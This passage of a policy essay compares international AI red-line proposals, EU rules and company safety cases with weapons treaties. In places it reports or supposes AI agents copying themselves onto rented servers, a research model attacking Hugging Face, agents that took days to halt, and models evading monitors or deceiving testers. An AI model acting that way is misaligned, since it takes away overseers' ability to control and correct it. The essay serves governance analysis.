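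The red line on copying is stricter than the weapons rules. A loitering munition may attack without anyone's help once it is in the air, but the red line requires a person to both approve each copy and assist with it. Read literally, it would stop the ticket company's agent from starting a second copy of itself to answer customers, even with permission, unless a person took part. The wording also covers what a system is able to do, and many agents can already start other agents, so a regulator would need a narrower definition to enforce it.

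The line on power has the opposite problem, because it depends on the imprecise word "unduly". IHL's ban on "excessive" civilian harm is also imprecise, but it requires the commander to compare the harm with the military advantage. The Beijing statement gives the ticket company nothing to compare the 360 servers with.

Both lines are addressed to AI systems, which can't have legal duties. The statement deals with this by putting the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". It also recommends that governments register large training runs and make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its Venice meeting, specifies that developers must prove to the authorities in their own country that they won't cross red lines.

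Neither statement has legal force. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic, which is well short of a commitment. The group has since turned to more immediate dangers. Its 2026 London declaration is mostly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control as a challenge still ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

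The Beijing statement cites as a precedent the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war, and it would forbid AI systems to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. It does not draw on the rules on human control of weapons or mention the talks on autonomous weapons, which had been going on for ten years by then.

### The Global Call and the Rome Declaration

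The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, puts weapons and AI autonomy on the same list. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. They urge governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The call lists no prohibitions, but its organisers offer examples without endorsing any of them. Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions appear under "AI uses", and self-replication appears under "AI behaviors". The weapons example would prohibit the "deployment and use" of systems that kill people without meaningful human control. The self-replication example would prohibit the "development and deployment" of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The prohibition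 on self-replication therefore starts earlier, at development, as the rewritten rule does.

A further example would prohibit developing any AI system that people could not immediately terminate if they lost "meaningful human control" over it. The organisers trace this to a set of guidelines from 2018. They borrowed the phrase from the weapons debate, and it serves the same purpose here, but the duty falls on whoever builds the system.

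The campaign is therefore the clearest case of using the weapons rules as a political precedent. It cites the US-China statement on nuclear weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on limits for AI, and also mentions Anthropic's refusal to drop its restriction on autonomous weapons. But the organisers base their treaty design on agreements that control what countries make and possess, such as those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and do not mention the CCW talks.

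Governments are unlikely to meet the deadline. The campaign had suggested that they endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit adopted a declaration on inclusive and cooperative development, which 91 countries and organisations endorsed. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration as voluntary and non-binding.

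Nobel laureates and other experts again addressed nuclear weapons and AI together in July 2026. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also states that no organisation should begin "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless it can monitor and halt those systems. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that more than 200 people took part in the meeting, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

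The nuclear provision reserves a single decision for humans, and the laureates want a treaty to protect human control over nuclear command. The provision on self-improvement restricts the work of building AI, and it binds both companies and the governments that permit that work. But the declaration does not ask for a treaty on self-improvement, and a company could go ahead with it if it believed it could halt its systems. In July 2026, OpenAI presumably believed it could halt its agents, but doing so took several days.

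Some campaigners want a simpler rule. A statement in October 2025, which Hinton and Bengio also signed, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban avoids the problem of the rented servers because it does not depend on what an agent does. But it would need a test for superintelligence that worked before any such system existed, and it would not cover a less capable agent that copied itself.

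### The EU code on loss of control

Of all these texts, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to law. The code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that applies to the most advanced models, lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

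Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They must also run lighter tests at certain points in its life cycle, which they may define by, for example, the computing power used in training or the tools the model can use. The code therefore has most of the parts of the rewritten rule. It binds the developer, applies during development and names the behaviour that ought to cause alarm, including self-replication and power-seeking.

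However, it sets no fixed limit. Each company divides a risk into measurable levels, mainly according to what its models can do, and decides which levels are acceptable and with what safeguards. It must justify these decisions to the EU's AI Office and allow a margin for error, including the possibility that a model deceived its testers. This lets the rule keep up with the technology, and the office can question a company's reasoning. But two companies could set very different limits for similar agents, as Austria feared armies would for human control.

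The code is also weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because the full assessment need not be finished until a model is about to go on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the European rules and a California law, covers released models and, "in some cases", the risk that internal models might get around human oversight. It is unclear how much of the code or the framework would have applied to the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

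Little in the chapter comes from the rules on human control of weapons. It covers weapons mainly because a model might help somebody build or obtain them. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the code and the GGE elements apply to almost entirely different systems.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to industries where failures can kill people. AI researchers have been extending it to earlier stages of a system's development for some time. At the first IDAIS meeting in 2023, Bengio wanted developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" a system, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent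 AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

OpenAI adopted the idea after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for what it does. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

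*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for training runs. After the team responsible for a run writes its case, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If the monitoring system raises a high-priority alert and nobody acknowledges it in time, the training pauses automatically. OpenAI also promises to publish the results of its investigations into serious misalignment.

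The automatic pause resembles the munition that disables itself when its search time runs out, since both take effect if people do nothing. This is a good default for a misaligned agent, which may act faster than its supervisors or hide from them. But the pause depends on an alert, so the training continues if an agent evades the monitoring system.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. This is a quantity limit set at zero, which is much easier to enforce than one set at 500 servers. But it can't last for a model's whole life cycle, because customers want agents that use the internet.

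These are company rules, so OpenAI can change them, and every leader with a veto works for the company whose model needs approval. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's post, and it might turn such practices into common standards. The practices are modelled on aircraft and power station engineering, where a regulator can refuse a licence. Weapons rules have no such regulator, since each government reviews its own weapons.

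### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to give the US government the power to block the training or deployment of AI models. The government could use it if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposes risk assessments for training and internal use as well as release, tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators with the same access as employees.

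One proposal addresses self-improvement directly by requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build later ones. An inspector could check this from two dates, which is much easier than applying a word like "unduly". But the wait would be useful only if evaluators could find a fault in that time. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief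 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits.

Critics say that Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous work, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The proposals are only an outline for legislation, and OpenAI's are vaguer. The case for both rests mainly on competitive pressure, and neither appears to be modelled on the rules for human control of weapons. Even so, the heads of two leading AI companies are asking for limits on research and development, whereas Türkiye insisted in Geneva that rules on weapons must not affect it.

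### Treaties on making and possessing weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention are in some ways a better model for AI than anything from the CCW talks. They prohibit developing and stockpiling the weapons, so they apply before any attack. They also require governments to stop private companies from making the weapons. The deleted paragraph on manufacture would have brought the GGE text a little closer to this approach.

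Both conventions also deal with a version of the server problem, because many dangerous germs and chemicals have peaceful uses. They permit a laboratory to keep a toxin if the type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose, such as developing a vaccine. A rule on AI could likewise permit 360 servers only if that is a reasonable number for selling concert tickets.

The test of purpose is much less useful for misalignment, because it depends on what the people who make or keep the material intend. The ticket company wants to sell tickets and the research company wants to run experiments, so both would pass, whatever their agents were pursuing. A rule on AI would have to take quantity into account even when everyone's intentions were good.

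Verification is harder too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has inspectors, who visit civilian factories as well as military sites. Its verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. An inspector can identify a nerve agent by taking a sample from a tank, but nobody can yet reliably identify a model's goals by examining its weights.

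Nuclear safeguards avoid some of these difficulties by tracking materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium in civilian plants and checks them by inspection. Its threshold for plutonium is about 8 kilograms, the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, because training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which few companies can make.

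Aguirre built on this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which proposed that governments cap the computation used to train any one system at 10²⁷ operations and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The caps are much closer to nuclear accounting than to a rule about a commander's judgement, even though he had once called the weapons talks a dry run. The essay has no legal force, but its limits are definite enough to put into a law.

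However, a fixed threshold may become outdated. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as they are now, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. When the Act passed, this threshold covered a handful of models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that it might cover hundreds within a few years, and expected the obligations to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

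Copying is a worse problem. If someone steals plutonium, the plant's accounts no longer balance, but a company whose agent copies its own weights to another country still has all of them. Treaties on materials were designed for things that cannot be in two places, so they are a poor guide to self-copying, the trigger that worries many of these scientists most.

Governments could still track the chips, and Amodei supports a bill that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips when they are sold abroad. The records would help governments find a secret data centre or a very large training run, but not a misaligned agent on rented servers, because those chips belong to a legitimate supplier who has already declared them. To find that agent, the supplier would need to know which program was using the servers and whether the customer had authorised it.
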